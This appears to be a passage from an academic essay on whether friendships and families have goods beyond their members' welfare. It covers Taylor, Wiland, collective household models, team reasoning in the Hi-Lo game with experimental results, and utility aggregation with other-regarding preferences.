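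Taylor's argument about friendship is stronger. He imagines two strangers in a stifling railway carriage. Each can see that the other is too hot, and each knows that the other can see it. When one remarks on the heat, neither learns anything, but from then on the heat is something they are enduring together. Taylor thinks friendship depends on this kind of common understanding, including a common understanding that the friendship is valuable. If Ana began to suspect that it meant much less to Ben than to her, the friendship would be in danger. In Taylor's view, we can't break their common understanding down into a fact about Ana and a fact about Ben.

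### Is every benefit a benefit to someone?

Welfarists reply that every benefit has to benefit somebody. Chandran Kukathas, whose argument Keba discusses, holds that a thing can be valuable only if it is at some point valuable to someone. He thinks groups have no interests apart from those of their members, so whatever is good for a group must be good for people in it. Wayne Sumner similarly treats talk about a group's welfare as either a metaphor or a way of referring to its members' welfare.

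Vuille applies this reply to friendship. He can't find any difference between saying that a friendship is good for the pair and saying that it is good for Ana and good for Ben. He points out that when the strangers in the carriage are hot together, each of them is still hot.

Keba thinks Kukathas's criticism doesn't apply to Taylor, because Taylor never denied that goods are good for individuals. On Keba's reading, Taylor claims only that we can't understand the value some goods have for individuals by studying each person in isolation. Ana's benefit from the friendship is hers, but we can't explain it without mentioning Ben and what they understand together. Amartya Sen's position in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) is compatible with this. He accepts that people's values depend deeply on one another's, but holds that we must still rely on the valuations of individuals.

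Both sides could agree on more if they separated what a shared activity is from who benefits from it. In *What Is Group Well-Being?* (2022), Wiland gives the example of baseball. A player can't steal a base unless she belongs to a team and is playing by the rules, so nobody could describe what she does by looking at her alone. But playing may still be good for *her*. Similarly, even if Taylor is right that a common understanding is more than two states of mind, it could still benefit Ana by 7 and Ben by 3.

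Three claims are therefore worth separating. The *joint production claim* is that people can produce some goods only together. The *interdependence claim* is that each person's benefit from a good depends on the others' participation. The *separate good claim* is that a pair or group can have a good that benefits none of its members.

### Producing a good together

Suppose a conversation between Ana and Ben is worth 10 in total, but worth nothing unless both of them take part. If $v$ is the value that a set of people can produce, then

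$$v(\{\text{Ana}\}) = v(\{\text{Ben}\}) = 0, \qquad v(\{\text{Ana}, \text{Ben}\}) = 10.$$

Ana's marginal contribution is how much she adds to the total by taking part. Without her there would be no conversation, so her contribution is 10. Ben's is also 10, for the same reason. Their contributions add up to 20, twice the value of the conversation, so we can't divide the credit by giving each person their marginal contribution.

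In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed avoiding this problem by averaging each person's contribution over all the orders in which people could join. Whether Ana or Ben joins first, the first adds nothing and the second adds 10. Each averages 5, so the two shares now add up to 10. Shapley derived his rule from several conditions, including that people who contribute equally should get equal credit.

But credit isn't the same as benefit. Ana had a family problem to talk over, so she might have gained 7 from the conversation and Ben only 3, although they contributed equally to it. The benefits add up to 10 without any averaging. The joint production claim is true of many relationships, but it is no reason to think their benefits are indivisible.

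### Benefits that depend on each other

Let $e_A$ be 1 if Ana pays attention to the conversation and 0 if she doesn't, and define $e_B$ in the same way for Ben. Their benefits are then

$$U_A = 7\,e_A e_B, \qquad U_B = 3\,e_A e_B.$$

Ana's utility would be additively separable if it were the sum of one part that depended only on her attention and another that depended only on Ben's. Her utility when both pay attention plus her utility when neither does would then equal the sum of her utilities in the two cases where only one of them does. Here the first sum is $7 + 0$ and the second is $0 + 0$, so no such split is possible. We can still say that Ana gains 7, but it makes no sense to ask how much of it comes from her own attention and how much from Ben's.

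Vuille ends up with a version of the interdependence claim. He finds no examples that fit Taylor's definition, so he looks for what friendships, love affairs, parties and sporting contests have in common. He suggests that each can be good for one person only if it is also good for somebody else. A guest can't enjoy a party where everyone else is bored, and a race is no challenge to a runner whose rivals don't care about winning. On his account, irreducibly social goods exist, but each is a good for the individuals involved. He admits that accepting his definition means giving up the political and moral conclusions Taylor wanted to draw.

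Legal philosophers have a related idea, that of participatory goods. Goemans, in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, describes these as public goods that people can enjoy only jointly, by taking part with others, and credits the term to Denise Réaume. For Réaume, such a good takes many people to produce, and their taking part together is also what makes it valuable. In *Can communal goods be human rights?* (1987), Jeremy Waldron similarly argued that we can't adequately explain what fellowship is worth to one person without considering what it is worth to everyone who shares it.

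Réaume and Waldron were mainly interested in rights. Ana can hardly have a right to a lively party, since the other guests would then have a duty to enjoy themselves. Réaume argued that one person's interest in a participatory good isn't weighty enough to justify such duties, so if anyone has a right to it, the group does. Her critics reply that individuals can have more limited rights, such as a right not to be shut out of a party that others are already holding. Either way, Ana can benefit from a lively party even if she has no right to one.

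Economists call such benefits relational goods. Carole Uhlaner introduced the concept in 1989 to help explain why people take part in politics when one person's effort rarely changes the result. She defined relational goods as goods that people can possess only by acting with particular others and mutually agreeing that the goods exist. A canvasser may want the company of her fellow campaigners, which she can't get by staying at home while they do the work. Benedetto Gui treats a meeting between people as a kind of production, so a visit to the barber might produce a friendly bond between barber and customer as well as a haircut.

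Robert Sugden explained some of these goods with Adam Smith's idea that people take pleasure in noticing that their feelings match. Smith observed that when we have read a poem too often to enjoy it alone, we can still enjoy reading it to a companion who doesn't know it. Interdependent utilities don't fully represent this pleasure, because they make Ana happier when Ben is happier, whereas Smith thought people could find comfort in sharing even their grief. To represent that comfort, we would have to add an input for how closely Ana's and Ben's feelings match, and the match could be worth a different amount to each of them.

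For Luigino Bruni, a relational good is the relationship itself, not something it produces. This sounds closer to Taylor's view. Yet when Bruni and Luca Stanca used the World Values Survey in 2008, they measured relational goods by the time people spent with family, friends and others, and compared it with each person's life satisfaction. People who spent more time with others tended to be more satisfied. The direction of cause is uncertain, because contented people may also be more sociable. Even if company does make people more satisfied, the finding supports the interdependence claim and not the claim that relationships have a separate good, since every survey answer was about one person's life.

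### Can a friendship go better when neither friend does?

The separate good claim really does conflict with the welfarist view. Let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be how well things go for Ana and for Ben. If the pair's good depends only on theirs, then

$$W = F(b_A, b_B)$$

for some function $F$, and two outcomes that are equally good for Ana and equally good for Ben must be equally good for the pair. If the pair has a separate good, one of these outcomes could be better than the other.

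If Ana cared about this separate good, a utility function could still represent her concern. Wiland gives the example of someone who cares whether scientists count Pluto as a planet, and Ana might care in the same way about how the friendship itself was doing. But we couldn't calculate how well the pair was doing from how well Ana and Ben were each doing. And if neither of them cared about the separate good, it would be missing from their utility functions.

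Wiland describes four views of how a group's well-being might depend on that of its members. On a reductive view, it depends only on their well-being. On an independent view, it doesn't depend on their well-being at all. A manufacturing firm might do well by making more widgets, whether or not its workers were happy. On a partial view, the members' well-being matters, but so does something else, such as whether the group achieves its mission. On the fourth view, some groups may have no well-being. Each person waiting for a Walmart to open can be better or worse off, but nothing seems to be good for the queue itself. Wiland suspects that different views are right about different groups, and warns that an account that works for a nation may not work for a friendship.

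To test the separate good claim, we need a friendship that improves while neither friend is better off. Suppose Ana and Ben have got along pleasantly for years by never mentioning some money he borrowed from her and lost. One night they talk about it, and from then on they are more honest with each other but also a little sadder. Many people would say their friendship is now better. If pleasure is all that makes a life go well, the friendship has improved although neither of them is better off.

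One way to resist this conclusion is to say that well-being includes more than pleasure. If it is good for people to have friends who are honest with them, then Ana and Ben have each gained something, even if they have lost more in other ways. Another way is to question what "better" means. Vuille discusses a man who can see that his watch is beautiful and accurate but dislikes wearing watches, so it is a good watch without being a good *for him*. Similarly, honesty may make this friendship a better example of its kind without benefiting Ana or Ben.

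A different case removes these complications. Suppose a husband and wife would each be equally well off together or apart, counting everything that can make a life go better. Neither minds which happens, they have made no promise that requires them to stay, and nobody else is affected. If the marriage had a good of its own, a counsellor who could easily keep them together for another ten years might have a reason to do so. But it is hard to see what that reason could be, and anyone who offers one is likely to mention something that would be good for the husband or wife.

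Work on the goods of friendship also makes the separate good claim look unnecessary. In *The Best Things in Life* (2011), Thomas Hurka explains much of the value of love and friendship by other goods they bring together, such as pleasure, knowledge, achievement and virtue. Ben makes Ana laugh, she knows him better than almost anyone does, they have achieved things together, and each cares about the other for his or her own sake. Each of these is a good in the life of one friend or the other. A critic who objects that this list leaves out the friendship uniting these goods still has to show that something remains that is good for neither friend, since finding them all in one person could also be good for Ana.

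Wiland suggests that well-being might also depend on groups in the opposite direction, so that a person is better off simply because her group is. His example is a cross-country race between teams from Arkansas and BYU, a university in Utah. Each team has seven runners, but only the fastest five count toward the score. Arkansas wins. The two teams' sixth runners finish in the same time, and BYU's sixth runner, who grew up in Arkansas, is just as pleased by the result as the Arkansas runner. Their achievements and attitudes are the same, yet Wiland finds it plausible that the victory benefits only the Arkansas runner.

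A sceptic can accept that judgement without supposing that a team has well-being. Perhaps belonging to a winning team is good for a runner, just as playing baseball may be, and this is a fact about her relation to the team. But if Wiland is right, whatever benefits the group also benefits its members, so it is even harder for the group to do better while none of them do.

A group and its members can also benefit each other. In another of Wiland's examples, a discovery raises a researcher's well-being from 50 to 60. This raises her department's from 500 to 510, which then raises hers to about 60.1. The effects keep shrinking, so her well-being never reaches 61. Wiland thinks this two-way dependence is most likely in groups that exist to look after their members and that their members identify with, such as families and unions. The separate good claim is more plausible for businesses, which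 don't exist mainly to benefit their workers. It has the least support for friendships and families, which matter most to Taylor's argument.

### Do couples spend money like one person?

Economists have a practical reason to divide what couples share. Surveys usually record what a household buys, not who uses it. For a long time, most economists treated a household as if it had a single utility function. In this *unitary* model, a couple's purchases depend on prices and their total income, but not on who earns it.

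The alternative is the *collective* model, in which each partner has a utility function and the couple's choices are efficient, meaning Pareto optimal among those they can afford. Under standard assumptions, the couple then chooses as if maximizing

$$\mu\,U_D + (1-\mu)\,U_H,$$

where $\mu$ is the weight on one partner's utility. Suppose Ben's sister Dora cares only about books and her husband Hugo only about records, and that the utility each gets is the logarithm of what the couple spends on them. With 100 dollars to spend, they will spend $100\mu$ dollars on books. If $\mu$ is 0.5, that is 50 dollars. If Dora gets a raise, Hugo takes a pay cut of the same size, and her weight rises to 0.6, they will spend 60. Their total income and the prices haven't changed, so the unitary model can't explain the extra 10 dollars.

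Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori tested both models in 1998 with Canadian surveys of household spending from 1974 to 1992. They relied on a property of individual demand known as Slutsky symmetry. Suppose the price of tea rises by ten cents, and a single woman gets just enough extra money to afford what she bought before. If she then buys two more packets of coffee a year, a ten-cent rise in the price of coffee, with similar compensation, should lead her to buy about two more packets of tea. A couple with one utility function should behave in the same way. In the collective model, a change in prices can also shift the weight $\mu$, which may upset the symmetry. But since all of the disturbance goes through that one number, it has to follow a particular pattern. If $S$ is the table of compensated effects of each price on each purchase, then

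$$S = \Sigma + u v^{\mathsf T}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is symmetric, $u$ lists how each purchase responds to the weight, and $v$ lists how the weight responds to each price. Economists need at least five categories of spending to test for this pattern, because with fewer the data can't contradict it.

Single people's spending was consistent with symmetry, but couples' spending departed from it in a way that fitted the collective model's predictions. The single people's result suggests that the couples failed the test for a reason connected with being two people, not because the theory of demand is wrong for everyone.

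Other studies have found that couples don't behave like one person. In the late 1970s, Britain replaced a tax allowance that mostly went to fathers with a cash benefit for mothers. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales (1997) found that families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Frederic Vermeulen (2009) used a Russian survey that followed the same households over time, so they didn't have to assume that different couples had the same tastes. They too rejected the unitary model and could not reject a general collective model, although that model is flexible enough to fit many patterns of spending. Orazio Attanasio and Valérie Lechene (2014) found that couples in rural Mexico responded efficiently when a government programme gave money to the women.

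Households don't always use their resources efficiently. In Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives farm separate plots, Christopher Udry (1996) found that families used much less labour and fertilizer on the women's plots than on similar plots that the men controlled. He estimated that this lost them about 6 per cent of their output. They could have made both partners better off by moving some labour and fertilizer to the women's plots and sharing the larger harvest. A utility function may still describe what each partner wants, even though the couples allocated their resources inefficiently.

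### What a budget leaves out

Even where the collective model succeeds, it doesn't measure what a marriage is worth. Suppose Dora gets a benefit $m_D$ from being married to Hugo, whatever they buy, and he gets $m_H$. The couple then maximizes

$$\mu\,(U_D + m_D) + (1-\mu)(U_H + m_H).$$

The new terms are the same whatever the couple buys, so for any given weight they don't change which purchases are best. With that weight fixed, the couple would buy the same books and records whether $m_D$ were 50, 0 or −50. $m_D$ may affect Dora's weight if caring less about the marriage gives her a stronger position in arguments about money. But her salary or her temper may also affect it, so we can't infer what she feels about Hugo from the weight.

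The surveys record only purchases, so they can't show whether the marriage has a good of its own, either. Two partners who value only what each gets from their marriage could have the same budget as two who believe their marriage has value beyond what it does for them.

Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel (2013) used a model of this kind to work out how much income someone living alone would need to be as well off materially as he was in a couple. They deliberately left out the value of companionship. Such a figure could help an insurer decide how much to pay Hugo if Dora died. He could then live as comfortably as before, however much he missed her.

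## Can thinking as "we" be replaced by individual preferences?

Suppose Ana and Ben get separated at a street festival, and neither has a working phone. They had talked about two cafés, a lovely one by the river and a drab one by the station, and each must guess where the other will go. Meeting by the river is worth 2 to each of them, meeting by the station is worth 1, and going to different cafés is worth 0.

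Game theorists call this the Hi-Lo game. In each cell of the table, the first number is Ana's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben: High (river) | Ben: Low (station) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: High (river)** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana: Low (station)** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Standard game theory can't derive the seemingly obvious answer that both should go to the river. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden concluded that people solve the game by asking "what should we do?" and then doing their part. They called this team reasoning. If they are right, some of what friends can do together doesn't come from either friend's preferences.

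### Why best replies don't single out High

In standard theory, each player chooses the best reply to what she expects the other to do. Ana should go to the river if she expects Ben there, and to the station if she expects him there, since meeting him at the station gives her 1 and missing him gives her 0. Meeting at either place is therefore an equilibrium. If $p$ is the probability that Ben goes to the river, Ana's expected utility is $2p$ at the river and $1-p$ at the station, so the river is better for her when $p > 1/3$.

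That isn't much confidence, but the theory gives her no grounds for it. Ben is in the same position, so each has a reason to choose High only if they expect the other to choose it.

Ana might decide that, since she has no idea what Ben will do, she should treat his options as equally likely. High is then worth 1 and Low 1/2. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, object that Ben doesn't choose at random. If Ana's argument were sound, he could follow it too and would certainly choose High, so she would be wrong to treat his options as equally likely. High may still be a sensible bet, but Ana hasn't derived it from the assumption that she and Ben are both rational and know it.

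### Caring more doesn't help

Now suppose that Ana's utility is her own payoff plus $a$ times Ben's. Because they always receive the same amount, her payoffs become $2(1+a)$, $1+a$ and 0. With $a = 0.5$, these are 3, 1.5 and 0. All the payoffs are multiplied by the same factor, so both equilibria remain and Ana still needs $p$ to be above 1/3. Interdependent utilities also only rescale the table, and a dislike of inequality changes nothing because the two payoffs are always equal. *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) shows that no weighted combination of a player's own payoff, the other's payoff and the equality between them solves the problem.

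Complete selflessness doesn't solve the problem either. *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) considers players who try only to do their best for each other. If Ben is at the station, the best thing Ana can do for him is to go there too.

Valuing the friendship itself makes High slightly harder to justify. Suppose any meeting is worth an extra 3 to each of them because they enjoy being together. The two meetings are then worth 5 and 4, and High is better for Ana only if $5p > 4(1-p)$, which means $p > 4/9$. The more they care about meeting, the less the choice of café matters, and the more confident Ana must be that her friend will choose High before she does.

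The prisoner's dilemma is a weaker test, because caring about the other player can be enough to make cooperation the best choice. In the housemates' version, cleaning alone is worth 1 and living in a shared mess is worth 2. Suppose each housemate gives 60 per cent of the weight to their own payoff and 40 per cent to the other's. Cleaning alone is now worth 2.2, more than the 2 from a shared mess, and leaving the other to clean is worth 2.8, less than the 3 from cleaning together. So each should clean whatever the other does. Gold and Colman say that equal weights turn their version of the dilemma into a Hi-Lo game, but with their numbers cooperating also becomes the best choice whatever the other player does.

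### A different way of reasoning

Best-reply reasoning always gives Ana conditional advice, such as "go to the river if Ben does". Changing how much she cares about Ben changes what she gains by following the advice, but she still doesn't know whether he will go. A team reasoner starts by ranking the four combinations of choices. Both going to the river ranks first, and Ana's part in that is to go. She has to believe that Ben is reasoning in the same way, but she can work out her own choice without first predicting his.

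Gold and Colman separate two changes. The first replaces Ana's preferences with the team's, and the second replaces Ana with the team as the agent whose choice is in question. In Hi-Lo the first change makes no difference, because Ana, Ben and the pair all rank the outcomes alike. Only the second can explain why High is the answer. This is why Bacharach, Sugden and Natalie Gold think standard theory lacks a way of reasoning rather than another preference. They treat individual reasoning as the special case of a team with one member.

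The argument applies to preferences about what people get, but Ana could also have preferences about what she does. Suppose she gains $k$ by going to the river, whether or not Ben is there. If $k$ is above 1, High is her best choice even when he is at the station. In *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, Hein Duijf uses the term "incompatibility claim" for the view that no such change of payoffs can replace team reasoning. He rejects the claim and treats team reasoning as a particular kind of payoff transformation.

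He seems to be right about representation. But we still need to know why Ana would value sitting by the river on her own. If she values it because going there was her part in the best thing she and Ben could do, she must have worked out what that best thing was before she could have the preference. Elizabeth Anderson's argument about the sisters who agreed to share the visits to their father has the same form.

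### What if the other person isn't thinking as "we"?

Suppose Ana thinks of herself and her sister as a team but doubts that her sister does. With the same costs and benefits as before, each gains 1 if both visit their father. If only Ana goes, she loses 1 and her sister gains 2. If the team's payoff is the sum of the sisters' payoffs, it is 2 when both go, 1 when only Ana goes, and 0 when neither goes.

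In Bacharach's theory, whether someone thinks as "we" depends on how she frames the situation, and a team reasoner takes into account the probability that the other person shares her frame. Ana should still go if that probability is zero, because 1 is better for the team than 0, even though going makes her worse off.

Sugden finds this troubling. In his theory, people reason as a team for mutual benefit and only when they have reason to believe others will too, so Ana may stay at home. In his later work, a practice is acceptable if it gives everyone more than they could guarantee for themselves, even when something else would be better for all of them. If Ana and Ben have always met at the station café, they could keep meeting there as a team, because neither can guarantee more than 0 alone. This is closer to how friends behave, but Gold and Colman point out that the theory then no longer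 singles out High.

Neither Bacharach nor Sugden thinks that rationality can require Ana to identify with a team. Bacharach sees identifying with a team as a psychological process, while Sugden sees it as a choice that nobody can assess as a means to an end without first settling whose ends count. The philosopher Susan Hurley disagreed, arguing that Ana can see, as an individual, that the two of them together could bring about outcomes she prefers. Gold and Colman reply that this privileges the individual's point of view, perhaps unjustifiably. Similarly, on Saturday night Ana would like to leave the washing-up for Sunday, but few people think that her point of view on Saturday should settle the matter just because that is when she is choosing. Gold and Colman expect a case for identifying with a group to rest on morality instead. For friends and sisters, that would make the relationship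 the most likely reason to think as "we".

### Commitments that two people hold together

Team reasoning describes how people work out what to do together, but not what they owe each other once they have begun. Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment addresses those obligations. In her best-known example, two people are out for a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to object, but a stranger who happened to be walking alongside would not be. Gilbert's explanation is that the two have jointly committed themselves to walking together, and that neither can cancel the commitment without the other's agreement.

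Suppose Ana and Ben are walking to the coast together, and halfway there each privately comes to prefer going home. Their preferences now agree, and any utility function based on what they want from the afternoon would rank going home above walking on. In Gilbert's view, they are still committed to reaching the coast until they call it off together. By contrast, Ben alone could release Ana from her promise to help him move. A joint commitment also needn't be morally good. Gilbert thinks it binds people even if one of them entered it under pressure, though she doesn't regard the resulting obligation as a moral one.

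Michael Bratman doubts that acting together requires anything so strong. He explains shared intention in terms of individual intentions. Each person intends that they walk to the coast together, their plans are compatible, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Two singers practising a duet would still be singing together even if they had agreed that either could stop at any time. Bratman's account seems to fit casual cooperation, while Gilbert's better explains why Ben would be hurt if Ana turned back without telling him.

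Philip Pettit was puzzled by Amartya Sen's claim that a committed person can act on a goal other than her own. Hans Bernhard Schmid answers that the goal may be one she shares with someone else, rather than hers alone or the other person's. When Ana helps Ben paint his kitchen orange, she doesn't want an orange kitchen for herself, but she loads her brush because the two of them are painting it together. This reading works less well for Sen's own example of an airline passenger who lowers the window shade for a stranger, because the two passengers share no obvious goal, except perhaps a peaceful flight. Some commitment seems to be plain respect for other people's aims, with no "we" involved.

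### Other routes to the river

Several theories try to explain why players choose High without treating the pair as an agent. The most direct adds a rule. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed that rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone whenever there is one. This rule gives the right answer but assumes what we wanted to explain, and Harsanyi and Selten regarded it as provisional.

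Harsanyi later gave it up because of an argument by Robert Aumann about the Stag Hunt. In Aumann's version, two hunters get 9 each if both go after a stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts hares, he gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Each hunter wants the other to go after the stag, whatever he plans to do himself, so neither learns anything from the other's promise to do so. Hi-Lo doesn't have this problem. If Ana were heading for the station, she would want Ben to know it, so he could believe what she told him, and one phone call would be enough for them to coordinate.

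Cognitive hierarchy theory assumes that people reason to different depths. The most naive players choose at random. Players at the next level (level 1) expect this and choose High because its expected payoff is greater ($1 > 1/2$), and players above them choose High because they expect others to. Gold and Colman object that many of these players would have false beliefs, since in a group of level-1 players, each would think the others were choosing at random. This is a good objection to the theory as an account of rationality, but real people often do underestimate one another.

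Another theory, virtual bargaining, has Ana and Ben each imagine what they would agree to if they could talk. They would plainly agree on the river. Gold and Colman object by citing Ronald Dworkin's remark about imaginary social contracts, that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Ana still needs a reason to expect Ben to keep an agreement they never made. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2013) favour a theory in which each player acts as though the other could anticipate her choice. If Ana imagines that Ben will foresee whatever she chooses and make his best reply, she expects 2 from High and 1 from Low.

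John Roemer proposes that Ana ask which choice she would most like both her and Ben to make, rather than which choice is best for her given Ben's. He calls this Kantian optimization. Ana chooses High, because she gets 2 if they both choose High and 1 if they both choose Low. The housemates would clean for the same reason, since 3 is more than 2. Roemer's method needs no group agent, and Ana consults only her own preferences. It is simplest when everyone faces the same options. When people contribute different amounts, Roemer has each person ask whether she would like everyone's contribution to rise or fall by the same percentage. The method is harder to apply when people have different tasks, as when Ana drives the van and Ben carries the boxes, because there is no single action for both of them to take.

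Apart from the added rule, all these rivals change how Ana reasons about Ben, and none gives her a new preference. So even if team reasoning is the wrong theory, a richer utility function would not by itself fill the gap.

### What people do in experiments

Almost everyone who plays Hi-Lo in a laboratory chooses High. Most of the rival theories predict this too, so experimenters have had to look for games in which the theories' predictions differ.

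Colman and colleagues paid 81 people to play five games with three options each. In one game, players received 8 pounds each if both chose the first option and 6 each if both chose the third. A player who expected her partner to choose the first could get 9 by choosing the second, leaving the partner with 5. For players who wanted as much money as possible for themselves, the only equilibrium was both choosing the third option. Yet 53 per cent chose the first and 15 per cent the third. Across the five games, between 53 and 86 per cent made the choice that was best for the pair, and at least three quarters of those who did expected their partner to do the same.

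These players knowingly gave up money. But a player in that game would also choose the first option if she expected her partner to choose it and valued her partner's money more than a third as much as her own. In all five games, a player who cared equally about both people's money would do best by making the team choice if she expected her partner to make it too. The results therefore count against selfish best-reply reasoning, but not against best-reply reasoning by players who care about each other's money.

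The same people also made choices framed as stories. When the story was about raising money for charity with a friend, 59 per cent chose the option that was best for the pair, but only 22 per cent did when it was about playing poker. In both cases the money really went to the players. The selfish option gained a player 1 pound in both stories and cost the partner more in the poker story, so the payoffs don't explain why people were more selfish there. We would expect this effect from Bacharach's theory of frames, although a charity story might also just make people feel more generous.

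In another game, the best outcome is hard to coordinate on. Suppose two players get 10 each if both choose A, 10 each if both choose B, and 9 each if both choose C, with no labels to tell A from B. People who consider only the size of the prize will choose between A and B at random, match half the time and average 5. A team reasoner may notice that C, though slightly worse, is the only option that stands out. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory in two coordination experiments. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

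In *Focal points revisited* (2017), Bardsley and Ule varied how much players lost by failing to match. If Ana would lose 3 points by choosing High alone, she would avoid it if she thought Ben was choosing at random, because she would expect to lose half a point. As a team reasoner who trusted him to do the same, she would still choose High. The results fitted team reasoning better. *Testing team reasoning* (2022) reports that people who identify with their group tend to coordinate better, but this doesn't show that identifying with the group changed how they reasoned.

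*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) reports an experiment in which 100 people divided valuable discs scattered on a grid between themselves and a partner. Each privately claimed any discs they liked, and a disc that both claimed was lost. Claiming everything could never reduce a player's own earnings, but if both did it, both got nothing. In each of the 24 games, between 35 and 63 per cent of players claimed everything. Most of the rest claimed one of the two shares in the most equal division available, and people favoured the discs nearer to them. When the layout suggested who should take what, pairs would on average have earned 43 per cent of the total value, compared with 40 per cent when it didn't.

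The researchers contrast players who use team reasoning with players who care only about their own money. But even a slight concern for Ben would make Ana leave the disc on his side alone if she expects him to claim it, because by claiming it too she would gain nothing and he would lose its whole value. Her belief about which discs he will claim and a little kindness explain much of the pattern. Earlier experiments suggest that most people can reason in either way and that small details of a game affect which they use.

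### Whose utility function is it?

Even if people do reason as teams, the mathematics of utility can survive. Ana and Ben's team can have a utility function $v$, with

$$v(\text{High}, \text{High}) = 2, \qquad v(\text{Low}, \text{Low}) = 1,$$

and 0 for the two combinations in which they miss each other. The team chooses the combination with the highest number, as any single decision-maker would. Nothing in the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions requires that the preferences belong to one person. Nor does the function imply that the pair has a good of its own, apart from what is good for Ana and for Ben, since it may rank outcomes entirely by how well the two of them do.

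We have to give up the assumption that only individuals have preferences, and that each person's actions follow from her own. The lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?* include a definition of team preference as a ranking "revealed in the team's decisions". This definition is open to the objection Sen made to defining individuals' preferences by their choices. To explain why Ana and Ben both head for the river, we need to know how they came to have a ranking as a pair and why each of them acts on it.

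Ana's own utility function conflicts with the one she and her sister share as a team. Ana's utility is highest when her sister visits their father and Ana doesn't, while the team's is highest when both visit. Each function is internally consistent, but Ana can't work out from either one which she should act on.

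## What happens when relational preferences are added up?

Ana and Ben can ask what the two of them should do, but a town council deciding where to build a clinic has to consider thousands of people, most of whom have never met. For such decisions, economists usually give each person a utility function and combine the functions into one ranking for the whole society. If the functions include people's concern for their friends and families, the ranking reflects that concern, so someone with many friends can count for more than someone with none.

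### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, derives it from three conditions:

- **Individual rationality.** Each person's preferences over lotteries meet conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's.
- **Social rationality.** The ranking of what is best for society meets them too.
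- **The Pareto principle.** If at least one person prefers $A$ to $B$ and nobody prefers $B$ to $A$, then $A$ is socially better.

It follows that some set of positive weights $a_i$ exists such that the social ranking follows

$$W = \sum_i a_i U_i.$$

An example helps explain why the answer is a sum. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ana gets a utility of 4 and Ben 0, or the other way round. Each expects 2, so each is indifferent between the toss and getting 2 for certain. In most versions of the theorem, the social ranking must then rank the two options equally. It also values a lottery at its expected value, so the value of 2 each must equal the average value of the two unequal outcomes, with no bonus for equality. The same reasoning, applied to every lottery, rules out any curve in $W$ and leaves only a weighted sum.

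Some people think this has an implausible implication. Suppose the council has one dose of a medicine that would help Ana and Ben equally. With equal weights, the sum is the same whether the council gives Ana the dose or tosses a coin for it, but many people share Peter Diamond's view that the toss is fairer.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary. Harsanyi gets equal weights by adding a fourth condition, that the ranking treats everyone alike. This requires comparing different people's scales, which he thinks we do all the time by imagining ourselves in other people's position, with their tastes and upbringing. For example, a family with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide who needs it most. He concedes that nobody can directly test whether similar people have similar feelings, but points out that we rely on the same assumption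 when we believe that other people are conscious.

Amartya Sen objected that numbers derived from lotteries may not measure how well anyone's life goes. Harsanyi replied with the example of a man who pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, so he must want it unusually badly, perhaps because he needs a deposit on a car. This example is a good reason to think that the risks people take show how strongly they want things. But Ana might take a large risk for her father's sake, and her wanting something that much doesn't by itself show that she benefits from it.

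According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi once called the Pareto condition the "individualism postulate". The name fits because the condition requires the social ranking to follow individuals' preferences whenever they agree. But it doesn't restrict what individuals may prefer, and Harsanyi expected most people's personal preferences to give extra weight to their family and friends.

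### Why the well loved count for more

Suppose that Ana and Ben each give a weight of 0.5 to the other's utility, and that nobody cares about Cal. The council can raise one person's private welfare by 1. If it chooses Ana, the formulas for mutual care give

$$\Delta U_A = \frac{1}{0.75} = \tfrac{4}{3}, \qquad \Delta U_B = \frac{0.5}{0.75} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

so total utility rises by 2. If it chooses Cal, total utility rises by 1. With equal weights, the council should help Ana even if the same money would do Cal nearly twice as much good.

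In a large population, concern for others can outweigh everything else. In a town of 10,001 people who each give a weight of just 0.01 to everyone else's private welfare, a benefit of 1 to one person adds 1 to her own utility and a total of 100 to other people's. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) cites a proof that other-regarding utilities almost entirely determine any social ranking that rises with each person's utility. This is a problem for Cal because people care more about some people than about others. If they cared equally about everyone, the effect would be harmless, since every benefit would grow by the same factor.

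An obvious remedy is to change the weights. If Ana's and Ben's utilities count for half and Cal's counts in full, helping Ana adds $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, the same as helping Cal. In general, let $a_{ij}$ be the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$'s utility. To count everyone's private welfare equally, we give $j$'s utility the weight

$$\lambda_j = 1 - \sum_{i \neq j} a_{ij},$$

which is 1 minus all the care that other people direct at $j$. This works because subtracting the care from each person's utility leaves only her private welfare.

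The remedy breaks down when someone receives too much care. Suppose Ben's sister Dora and her husband Hugo have a baby, Iris. Ben, Dora and Hugo each give a weight of 0.5 to Iris's utility, and Iris is too young to care about anybody. If we leave aside what the adults feel about one another, their utilities each have a weight of 1, and Iris's has

$$\lambda_{\text{Iris}} = 1 - 3 \times 0.5 = -0.5.$$

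The adults' utilities already include her private welfare one and a half times, so the planner has to subtract half of it to count it once.

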